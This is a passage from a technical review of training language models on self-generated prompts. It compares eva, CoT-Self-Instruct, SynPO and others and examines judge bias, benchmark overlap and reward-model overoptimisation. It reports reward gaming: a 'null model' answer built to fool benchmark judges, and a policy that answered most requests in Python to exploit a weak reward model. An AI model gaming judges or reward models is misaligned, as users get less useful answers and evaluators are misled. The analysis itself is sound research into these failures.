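That collapse is the most dramatic result in the paper and the hardest to attribute to the prompts. Three rounds of 20,000 prompts use all of UltraFeedback. When Ye and colleagues trained on the same 60,000 prompts in a single round, the model reached 58.9%, and smaller rounds of new prompts raised the win rate each time. They suggest that a network can lose some of its ability to learn during training, but eva's run with 20,000 prompts per round involved just as much training and showed no such loss. They also say they had no time to search extensively for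 good settings. An unlucky run or poor settings seem at least as likely a cause as a fault in ordinary prompts, and repeating the experiment with a few more seeds would show which it was.

The single round on 60,000 prompts is also the best test of what a developer can do after using every prompt in the pool. Two rounds of eva after that raised the win rate from 58.9% to 59.6% and then to 61.9%. Ye and colleagues report that training for longer on a fixed set of prompts does not match eva's results, so new versions of the prompts seem to add something that repeating the old ones can't.

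### Rewriting during online training

The online version of eva, which rewrites prompts throughout training, did better. These results use RLOO.

| Training prompts | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.3 | 47.11 |
| 10,000 from UltraFeedback | 52.6 | 54.23 |
| Eva, 10,000 in total | 57.3 | 55.02 |
| Eva, 20,000 in total | 60.5 | 57.10 |
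| Eva, 30,000 in total | 62.4 | 61.04 |
| 60,000 from UltraFeedback | 62.7 | 62.91 |

All the eva runs started from the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. On Arena-Hard, eva with 30,000 prompts came within 0.3 points of a run with six times as many original prompts, and on AlpacaEval 2 it came within two points. This is an impressive result for developers with only 10,000 prompts.

It still doesn't show that a rewritten prompt helps more than a new one. The table has no run on 20,000 or 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which might have matched or beaten eva. The only comparison at equal size is at 10,000 prompts, where eva leads by 4.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with RLOO, and by 2.9 and 0.3 with an online form of DPO. Because of eva's warm-up phase, more than half of the prompts in its RLOO run were originals. A 4.7-point lead from replacing fewer than half of the prompts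 is hard to dismiss, though it again comes from one run of one 9-billion-parameter model.

### Planned prompts against real requests

Yu and colleagues compared CoT-Self-Instruct, in which a model plans each prompt before writing it, with a control set of requests from real users. For each set of prompts, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 pairs of responses. They tested each model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The first two columns of figures below average the two benchmarks for each judge, and the last is Yu and colleagues' average of all four results.

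| Training prompts | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo | Judge: GPT-4o | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.7 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| WildChat | 50.9 | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| WildChat, filtered | 58.4 | 43.1 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 52.4 | 42.6 | 47.4 |
| Self-Instruct, filtered | 55.4 | 42.8 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 60.3 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 61.7 | 47.6 | 54.7 |

Ordinary requests from WildChat account for almost 20 points of the improvement over the starting model. Prompts from plain Self-Instruct did no better than these requests, and slightly worse after filtering, so having a model write the prompts brought no benefit by itself. Adding planning did help, as CoT-Self-Instruct led WildChat by 7.1 points without filtering and 4.0 with it.

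The four-point lead is the fairer figure because the seeds for CoT-Self-Instruct were WildChat requests that had already passed the RIP filter. Even its "unfiltered" prompts were therefore modeled on filtered ones.

Filtering the WildChat requests improved the result by more than seven points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but made almost no difference with GPT-4o. Replacing WildChat with Self-Instruct prompts also made almost no difference with GPT-4o. Only the planned prompts stand out under both judges, which makes their advantage more credible than any single average would. However, Yu and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor repeated training runs for these results.

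Something about the planning instructions matters a good deal. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues tested a version that asked the model for its reasoning but didn't tell it to list common features and make a plan. Its overall average was 46.6, slightly below plain Self-Instruct and seven points below the version with those steps. That is a surprisingly large difference between two ways of asking a model to think first, and a repeat with other seeds would be useful here too.

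Yu and colleagues also tried online DPO, where training on filtered CoT-Self-Instruct prompts gave an average score of 67.1, compared with 63.1 for WildChat requests. However, they filtered only the synthetic prompts. Filtering had improved the WildChat result by almost exactly four points in the offline experiment, so filtering alone could explain the difference.

The online results also raise a question about the benchmarks, because the gains differed so much between them. Switching from offline to online DPO on WildChat requests raised the win rate from 49.1% to 80.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only from 42.6% to 45.5% on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4 Turbo on four out of five requests, yet still lost more often than not to an older GPT-4 on harder ones. The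 model had probably learned something that GPT-4 Turbo rates especially highly as a judge.

Yu and colleagues' experiments in mathematics and science avoid this difficulty because a program checked the answers. After training on 893 problems from s1k, a collection of challenging questions, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.6% on four tests. After training on 893 filtered problems from CoT-Self-Instruct, it averaged 54.2%. The s1k problems may have been too hard for a model of that size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. But training on CoT-Self-Instruct problems also produced scores 11 points higher than training on 10,000 problems from another public collection. This is the clearest advantage for generated prompts in any of these experiments, and it comes from training without a reward model.

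### Earlier results and their controls

SynPO and Self-Rewarding Language Models are often cited as evidence that models can improve themselves with their own prompts. Both report large gains, but neither paper's main experiment isolates the effect of the prompts.

Over four rounds of SynPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, both models peaked after the third round, Llama at 32.5% and Mistral at 24.1%, and declined slightly in the fourth. Dong and colleagues compare this with training on UltraFeedback's own preference data, which gave Llama 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.2% on Arena-Hard. The two methods differ in their responses and number of rounds as well as their prompts.

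SynPO's preferred responses come from a copy of the model trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 18,000 seed prompts. Fine-tuning Llama directly on those answers and then running preference training on the same prompts, without any generated ones, raised its win rate to 24.6%. This was a gain of 19 points, compared with SynPO's 27.

A separate experiment by Dong and colleagues does isolate the effect of the prompts. They took 20,000 prompts from each of three sources, trained Llama for one round and built the response pairs in two ways. Either the response improver supplied the preferred answer, or a scoring model picked the best and worst of five sampled responses. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with ordinary win rates in brackets.

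| How the pairs were made | SynPO prompts (%) | UltraFeedback prompts (%) | Self-Instruct prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response improver | 24.3 (24.5) | 23.8 (25.6) | 21.7 (21.4) |
| Best and worst of five samples | 9.2 (5.3) | 7.8 (6.2) | 9.1 (4.6) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that SynPO's prompts lead to better models. The lead over UltraFeedback is 0.5 points in one row and 1.4 in the other, and it reverses in the ordinary win rates. It would be safer to conclude that 20,000 prompts of either kind work about equally well. Changing how the responses are made, on the other hand, moves the result by about 15 points. (The settings must have differed from those of the main experiment, where one round of SynPO brought Llama to only 10.6%.)

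Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al.) reports ordinary win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 9.94% after supervised fine-tuning, 15.38% after one round of DPO and 20.44% after two. The model has 70 billion parameters, whereas most results come from models with 7 to 9 billion. But a different model wrote the prompts, and Yuan and colleagues did not run a comparison with an equal number of human-written prompts. The average answer also became more than twice as long, which they acknowledge may have contributed to the higher win rate.

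### How much of the gain is length?

Results on AlpacaEval 2 suggest that longer answers also contribute to eva's gains. In the second round of DPO, the ordinary win rate rose by 3.9 points, from 51.68% to 55.53%, but the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for longer answers, rose by only 0.3 points.

The Arena-Hard win rates for eva are not adjusted for answer length. Ye and colleagues list average answer lengths for 16 of their models, including the starting model and those trained on new prompts. Across these 16, the correlation between answer length and Arena-Hard win rate is 0.93. Length may not cause the wins, since a thorough answer to a difficult request is often both longer and better. The relationship also weakens at the upper end, where the model with the longest answers scores 59.5% and the best model's answers are slightly shorter. Still, a length-adjusted Arena-Hard score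 would be more informative than another round of training.

Answer length matters less when comparing rewritten prompts with new ones. After two rounds with 10,000 prompts each, the eva model's answers were only 2% longer than those from the model trained on new prompts. With 20,000 prompts a round, they were 37% longer, which is another reason to treat the 20,000-prompt comparison with caution.

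### Can the judge be trusted?

The usual justification for using a model as judge comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench and found that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. Dubois and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena across 38 models. But those models range from very weak to very strong, and a benchmark can rank them correctly without being able to distinguish two versions of Gemma that differ by one round of training.

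Judges are much less reliable when they must pick which of two answers is correct. On such pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging instructions picked the right answer only 56.57% of the time, not far above guessing.

In one MT-Bench example from Ye and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 judged practically the same program differently when it came from the model before eva training and the model after it. The question asks for a program that finds the median of two sorted lists in linear time with constant memory. GPT-4 gave the earlier model 8 out of 10, partly for not explaining that the task is impossible, although it is possible. GPT-4 found nothing to correct in the later model's answer.

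Biases shared by the reward model and the benchmark's judge can distort win rates, because they don't average out over many questions as random errors do. If the reward model learned from GPT-4's ratings, such as those in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also judges the benchmark, training can raise the win rate by producing responses that GPT-4 prefers but people don't. Ye and colleagues found that eva gained more from better reward models on AlpacaEval 2 than on other tests, and suspect that the reward models' training data may be the reason. Yuan and colleagues raise a similar concern about using one language model for rewards and another for evaluation.

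When two runs use the same reward model, a bias it shares with the judge inflates both scores, so it distorts a comparison between generated and human prompts less. The exception is when the reward model also selects the prompts. In CoT-Self-Instruct, Athene-RM-8B both filters the prompts and ranks the responses, so the filter favours prompts on which the policy's answers already score well with that model. This may be why filtering helped so much with one judge and so little with the other.

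Tests with fixed answers are less affected by a judge's preferences. On six such tests of knowledge and reasoning, a round of eva with DPO changed no score by more than about 0.6 points, so the 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard did not come from a general increase in knowledge. Yuan and colleagues' model declined slightly over the two rounds of DPO, falling from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult school science questions.

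### Training prompts that resemble the test

A benchmark is held out if its prompts are absent from the training data. Generated prompts can include none of the benchmark's prompts and still resemble them more than ordinary requests do.

Arena-Hard contains prompts that GPT-4 Turbo rated highly for qualities such as complexity and problem-solving, and most of them are technical. Eva's rewriting instructions emphasize much the same qualities, and Ye and colleagues found that eva shifts the training mix towards mathematics and code over successive rounds. A model trained with eva therefore practices the kind of request that Arena-Hard contains. AlpacaEval 2 is easier. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the complexity of its 805 instructions from 1 to 10, and 600 of them scored 4 or lower. This difference may explain, at least as well as length does, why offline eva gains so much on Arena-Hard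 and so little on AlpacaEval 2. Whether eva's focus on complex, technical prompts is a flaw depends on what the developer's users ask for.

Actual overlap is more serious, and the SynPO results probably include a case of it. Dong and colleagues report that SynPO raised Llama's average on six standard tests by five points. About three of those points come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where the score rose from 45.4% to 63.7%. But TruthfulQA is one of the sources of UltraFeedback, and SynPO's seeds are a random 18,000 of UltraFeedback's 61,000 prompts. Unless someone removed them, roughly three in ten of UltraFeedback's TruthfulQA prompts would have been among the seeds, together with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The control trained on UltraFeedback also improved on TruthfulQA, to 59.5%.

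Developers can also fit a method to a benchmark without training on its prompts, by choosing settings based on the benchmark results. Xiao and colleagues chose what share of easy prompts to keep based on such results. Ye and colleagues compared eight selection signals and several ways of rewriting prompts on the same benchmarks as their main results, so eva had several chances to score well, while the control had one. Yu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using about 470 separate prompts to choose which version of each trained model to test.

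### Deliberate cheating and human judgment

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested how far a score can depart from quality by using a "null model" that gives every prompt the same irrelevant answer, worded to win. The paper reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and scores of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. All three are higher than eva's best results.

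Nobody suspects that eva or CoT-Self-Instruct raised their win rates with a similar trick. Their policies never receive the benchmark judge's verdicts during training, so they are unlikely to find by chance an answer that someone had to design. But the experiment shows that a high win rate does not guarantee a useful answer, and that length control does not protect against other tricks.

Researchers still treat these benchmarks as standard. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in judge models, cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as scalable ways to evaluate models. But the reference answers in AlpacaEval 2 and in this version of Arena-Hard come from GPT-4 models released in 2023. A 60% win rate means that a small model often beats one that is now several generations old, so win rates are more useful for comparing training methods than for judging how good the small model is by current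 standards.

Human evaluation could settle some of these doubts, but little has been done. Yuan and colleagues used 50 test prompts to compare each version of their self-rewarding model with a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Three people judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Later versions won by larger margins, which agreed with GPT-4's judgments. However, the judges were the paper's own authors, and the comparison tested only whether further training helps. Ye and colleagues and Yu and colleagues relied on model judges for their comparisons with human prompts.

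## Why can a reward model fail on unfamiliar prompts?

A reward model's scores are predictions based on a limited set of comparisons, so they can be wrong when a prompt or response is unlike anything in that set. Errors in the scores change what the policy learns, because the scores determine which responses training reinforces and, in most automatic curricula, which prompts the policy practises on.

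*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers. It learns that longer is better, and this works until the policy's answers grow longer than any in the data. A new prompt can cause the same failure immediately, even if the policy hasn't changed. If a curriculum rewrites a question to ask for a one-sentence answer, this reward model will still score three paragraphs higher.

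### Two kinds of shift

A response shift occurs when the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source than those in the reward model's training data. Ordinary preference training constantly causes this shift because the policy changes with every update. A curriculum that generates new prompts adds a prompt shift, and it usually increases the response shift too, since new kinds of requests need new kinds of answers.

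Wang and colleagues attribute the growing gap between true and learned reward to strong optimisation. A change in prompts can also widen the gap, even without any optimisation.

### Early tests with translated text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured shifts in prompts and shifts in responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a public OpenAssistant reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared, where the prompt was the text to summarise. They machine-translated the English prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German.

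Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred summary higher, so guessing would give 50%. Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The Bradley-Terry formula calculates confidence from the difference between the two scores. A model that is 80% confident but right only 65% of the time has a calibration error of 15 percentage points.

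| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. When the responses were already unfamiliar, unfamiliar prompts lowered accuracy by just 1.3 points more. These results initially seem encouraging for anyone who trains on generated prompts.

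In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the prompts, with increasing frequency. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. The reward model must therefore have judged many summaries without making much use of the text they were meant to summarise. That can work for summaries, because the more fluent and specific summary is often better. But if a prompt asks for a poem without the letter "e", a reward model that ignores the prompt can't check that condition.

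Translation also leaves the task unchanged, whereas a curriculum that adds conditions to a prompt or moves it to another subject changes what counts as a good answer. This experiment did not test such changes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) still cites these figures as evidence on how reward models generalise, but it attributes the 65.7% to random word replacement when it came from translation.

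LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, using the formula

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big),$$

which is high when both responses score low. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar example, this measure would rank them correctly 63% of the time when only the prompt had changed, compared with 50% for guessing. It managed 73% when only the responses had changed. One likely weakness is that the measure depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which comparison data leave undetermined for each prompt.

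### Explicit and implicit reward models

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but the finished policy implies one:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A developer can use this implicit reward to grade responses to new prompts instead of training a second model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested whether the implicit reward is as accurate as an explicit reward model, which outputs a score directly. They built both kinds from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained each on one of three preference datasets, and tested it on that dataset and five others.

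The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit model in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

Those datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each shift separately with the 2-billion-parameter model. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, which the same people had labelled. To test response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two Llama models write new responses. The explicit model did better in both tests.

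Their last experiment is closer to a curriculum. They trained both reward models on UltraFeedback and then ran two further rounds of DPO on a different set of prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

| Reward model | Before any DPO | First DPO | New prompts, round 1 | New prompts, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

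Training on prompts that were new to the reward model produced a gain of 3.8 points with the explicit model but only 1 point with the implicit one. A less accurate reward model can therefore greatly reduce the benefit of new prompts. The experiment didn't include a run on familiar prompts, so we can't tell from it how much the unfamiliarity of the new ones reduced the gains.

In a follow-up, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But they did as well or better on mathematics and code, where the prompts differed much more from the training data.

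Razin and colleagues explain this by how explicit and implicit reward models learn. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole text, and two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations. An implicit model computes its score from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

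Researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. The implicit reward model recognised 99.3% of the cycles in unseen examples, slightly more than the explicit reward model, yet it could not produce a single correct cycle.

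These results make it hard to give one figure for the effect of new prompts. Prompts can shift through paraphrasing, a move from Reddit posts to news articles, or a move from chat to programming tasks, and a reward model that handles one of these shifts may fail on another.

### Newer reward models on new prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unpublished requests from real users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, whose prompts came from existing tests.

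Most of that drop may come from the new test's format and difficulty rather than from unfamiliar prompts. In the original test, the reward model picks the better of two responses. In the new one, it mostly picks the best of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of 50%. Suppose a reward model ranks the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would rank the good response above all three bad ones only 73% of the time. The new tasks are also designed to be harder.

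For one category, Malik and colleagues added a condition to each of 160 user requests, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checked which responses met it. The best model in their main table got 66.3% right, though it scored 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, which Kuba and colleagues used in their main experiments with Language Self-Play, got 45.6%. Two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which Ye and colleagues tried with eva, got 40.3% and 37.5%.

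Adding conditions is one of the main operations in Evol-Instruct, the method eva uses to rewrite prompts, so rewriting tends to produce the kind of prompt that reward models grade worst. The same models did well on other requests from the same log, so the users' requests were not themselves the difficulty.

More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the datasets ranged from two prompts (600 comparisons) to 1,000 prompts (300,000 comparisons). For each of 128 new prompts, each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the large model scored the pick.

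The highest quality a small reward model could reach on the new prompts rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Between the smallest and largest datasets, $M$ grew 500-fold but $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by only 40%. A formula based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact relationship is uncertain. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of more prompts from that of more comparisons, because the two always rose together.

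Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gain from a simplified theory. In it, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and only a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. With $K$ as the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The parameter $p$ roughly represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The theory uses a single $p$ for all prompts, but it is probably lower for unfamiliar ones. With 100,000 comparisons and $p=0.1$, the data can support a gain of up to about $4.4\sigma$. With $p=0.001$, the limit falls to $3.3\sigma$. Increasing $K$ stops raising the limit at about $K=10$ in the first case and $K=5$ in the second. If this is right, the same amount of optimisation could be safe on familiar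 prompts and excessive on generated ones.

### How overoptimisation grows

The usual curves for reward overoptimisation come from experiments by Gao and colleagues. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies and measured the policies' scores under the gold model.

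They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO. They expressed both results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

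$R$ is the gain in gold score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Under both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-$n$ would peak at $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The formula for reinforcement learning probably doesn't hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope would be infinite.

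Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation against them did less harm, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar result, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

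The problem persists even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods. It fit much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but only about as well as a quadratic in $d$, so the curve's logarithmic term may not matter much.

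Gao and colleagues drew all their prompts from one broad collection of instructions, so their curves mainly show the effect of response shift. The curves start at zero by definition and follow the policy as it moves away from its starting point. On an unfamiliar prompt, the proxy may already be unreliable at $d=0$. The curve for such prompts might rise less steeply or peak earlier, but nobody has measured it.

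### Which prompts does the KL penalty cover?

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without it reached the same gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping training earlier. They warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty is still useful if it stops training near the peak gold score.

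With a curriculum, however, the penalty applies to generated prompts rather than users' prompts. In Ye and colleagues' objective, both the reward and the penalty are averages over the prompts the creator generates, so nothing in the formula directly limits how far the policy's answers to users' prompts can move.

The effect of mixing in older prompts is easy to work out. Offline eva trains on a mix of 20% original and 80% rewritten prompts, so the average divergence over the mix is

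$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{mix}}=0.2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{original}}+0.8\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rewritten}}.$$

Since the divergence can't be negative on either kind of prompt, it can be up to five times the average on the original prompts. For example, the average could be 3 with a divergence of 15 on the original prompts if the policy hadn't changed on the rewritten ones. Such an extreme split is unlikely, because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, and a change on one kind usually carries over to others. But in the last phase of online eva, every training prompt is a rewrite, so the average doesn't limit the divergence on the original prompts.

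### How a curriculum can select errors

Ranking prompts by reward gap creates a further problem, because reward-model errors also produce gaps. Gao and colleagues describe the basic effect for responses. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent random error, picking the highest score partly picks the luckiest error. When both parts follow bell curves, the share of a score difference that reflects real quality is, on average,

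$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

The same reasoning applies to choosing prompts. In a hypothetical example, the policy writes six responses to each of three prompts, and both true quality and error follow bell curves. For six draws, the expected gap between the highest and lowest score is 2.53 standard deviations.

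| Prompt | Standard deviation of true quality | Standard deviation of error | Expected reward gap | Real difference between highest- and lowest-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2.53 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 2.83 | 0.57 |

On prompt A, all six responses are equally good, so the gap comes entirely from error. On prompt B, quality and error contribute equally, which gives a total standard deviation of 0.71. A curriculum that samples prompts in proportion to their gaps would pick A 1.41 times as often as B, although the policy can learn nothing about quality from A. If the curriculum sampled in proportion to variance, it would pick A twice as often as B.

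Prompt C is probably the more realistic danger. Its responses differ in quality just as much as B's, but the curriculum would favour C because the reward model's errors on it are twice as large. These errors widen the gap between the model's scores by 58% and cut the real difference in quality between the preferred and rejected response by more than a third. The model would rank a random pair of responses correctly about 65% of the time on C, compared with 75% on B.

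Repeated rewriting could make this worse. Suppose one prompt in five resembles A, the rest resemble B, and every rewritten prompt behaves like its original. If training used only the rewrites, prompts like A would make up 26% of the set after one round, 33% after two and 41% after three. Eva mixes original prompts back in, which would slow this increase.

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar prompts do more harm when they point in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated from one prompt to the next, the updates tend to cancel out, and training on these prompts mostly wastes computation. If the reward model always gives higher scores to longer answers or a certain format, every such prompt pushes the policy the same way. The curriculum then selects the prompts on which that bias is strongest.

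LeVine and colleagues' results suggest that the danger may come less from unfamiliar prompts than from the unfamiliar responses they call for. When the researchers translated only the prompts, the calibration error fell even though accuracy dropped slightly. The most likely reason is that the two summaries' scores moved closer together, and these smaller gaps would make a curriculum less likely to choose such prompts. When the researchers translated the responses, accuracy fell and the calibration error rose, so the reward model stayed too confident in its wrong answers, and errors of that kind produce large gaps.

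### What happened in Language Self-Play?

Kuba and colleagues saw a reward model fail badly while developing Language Self-Play, in which one model learns both to write difficult prompts and to answer them. They used the OpenAssistant reward model that LeVine and colleagues had tested two years earlier. The Solver, which writes the answers, began answering most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

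This fits the earlier finding that the reward model made little use of the prompt. If code scores well whatever the request, a policy can earn a high reward on every prompt by writing code. The reward model's 72% accuracy on summaries did not reflect this weakness, because people comparing summaries never had to choose between prose and Python.

The Challenger earns more when the Solver scores badly, so in principle it should have worked against the trick by looking for requests on which Python gets a low reward. Either there were too few of these requests or it didn't find them quickly enough.

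The reward model seems to have been a poor guide even without self-play, which is evidence against blaming the generated prompts. In the same paper, Kuba and colleagues report that higher rewards from this model did not lead to higher AlpacaEval scores for any method they tried, including ordinary GRPO on prompts from the Alpaca dataset.

Replacing the reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B helped a great deal. On AlpacaEval, the zero-sum version of Language Self-Play then won 40.1% of comparisons with the starting model, the version with an added quality score won 40.6%, and GRPO on Alpaca's prompts won 40.9%. The starting model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, with the rest split between ties and losses. With the better reward model, self-generated prompts did about as well as an existing dataset, at least for a policy with 3 billion parameters.

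### Does eva select errors?

Eva tests the error-selection argument more directly because it samples prompts by their reward gap. Ye and colleagues assume that the reward comes from an oracle that is always right and stays fixed during training. Under that assumption, every gap is real and prompts like A can't exist. Their experiments use a learned reward model instead of an oracle.

If errors had caused many of the large gaps, a better reward model should have noticeably improved the results. Ye and colleagues tried using a better reward model twice, and the table shows the scores after one round of eva.

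| Training method | Reward model | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 60.1 | 55.35 | 8.90 |
| DPO | Skywork, 27 billion | 60.3 | 56.12 | 8.75 |
| SPPO | PairRM, 0.4 billion | 58.9 | 51.86 | 8.78 |
| SPPO | PairRM, 8 billion | 60.2 | 52.71 | 8.89 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that eva's gains grow with the quality of the reward model. Five of the six comparisons fit this conclusion, but the improvements are at most 1.3 percentage points on Arena-Hard and 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2, which is small for a 20-fold increase in size over PairRM. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

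Small gains could mean that reward-model errors did little damage, or that the larger models make many of the same errors. The second explanation is plausible given how poorly Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model checked added conditions, but the experiment can't show which is right. It also used the better model both to choose prompts and to grade responses. Using it for only one of these jobs would show which matters more.

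Eva's comparison of selection signals is more encouraging. Prompts with large reward gaps gave much better results than prompts with small ones. This suggests that large gaps are not mostly error, unless the benchmark's judge shared the reward model's biases.

These experiments were short, however, and used a 9-billion-parameter policy. Ye and colleagues themselves warn that as the policy changes, eva can generate prompts outside the reward model's training distribution, and that the reward model would then need further training. They add that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases or hallucinations. Shen and colleagues, who used much larger models, found misleadingly high scores on new prompts, which suggests that the concern is real.

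No study has isolated how much overoptimisation comes from generating prompts. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with new prompts, the policy changed along with the prompts. Kuba and colleagues found that high rewards didn't improve benchmark scores with any of their methods, and Ye and colleagues didn't compare the learned reward with an independent measure of quality during training.

Researchers could answer the question by modifying Gao and colleagues' design slightly. They would train one proxy on a fixed set of prompts, then optimise identical policies against it on three kinds of prompts: more from the same source, rewrites of randomly chosen prompts, and rewrites of prompts with large gaps. Comparing the gold scores at equal proxy scores would show what rewriting and selection each contribute. But the gold model is itself a learned reward model and may also misjudge responses to generated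 prompts, so part of the test would need human judges or tasks with answers a program can check.

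## What happens when training prompts stop resembling users' requests?

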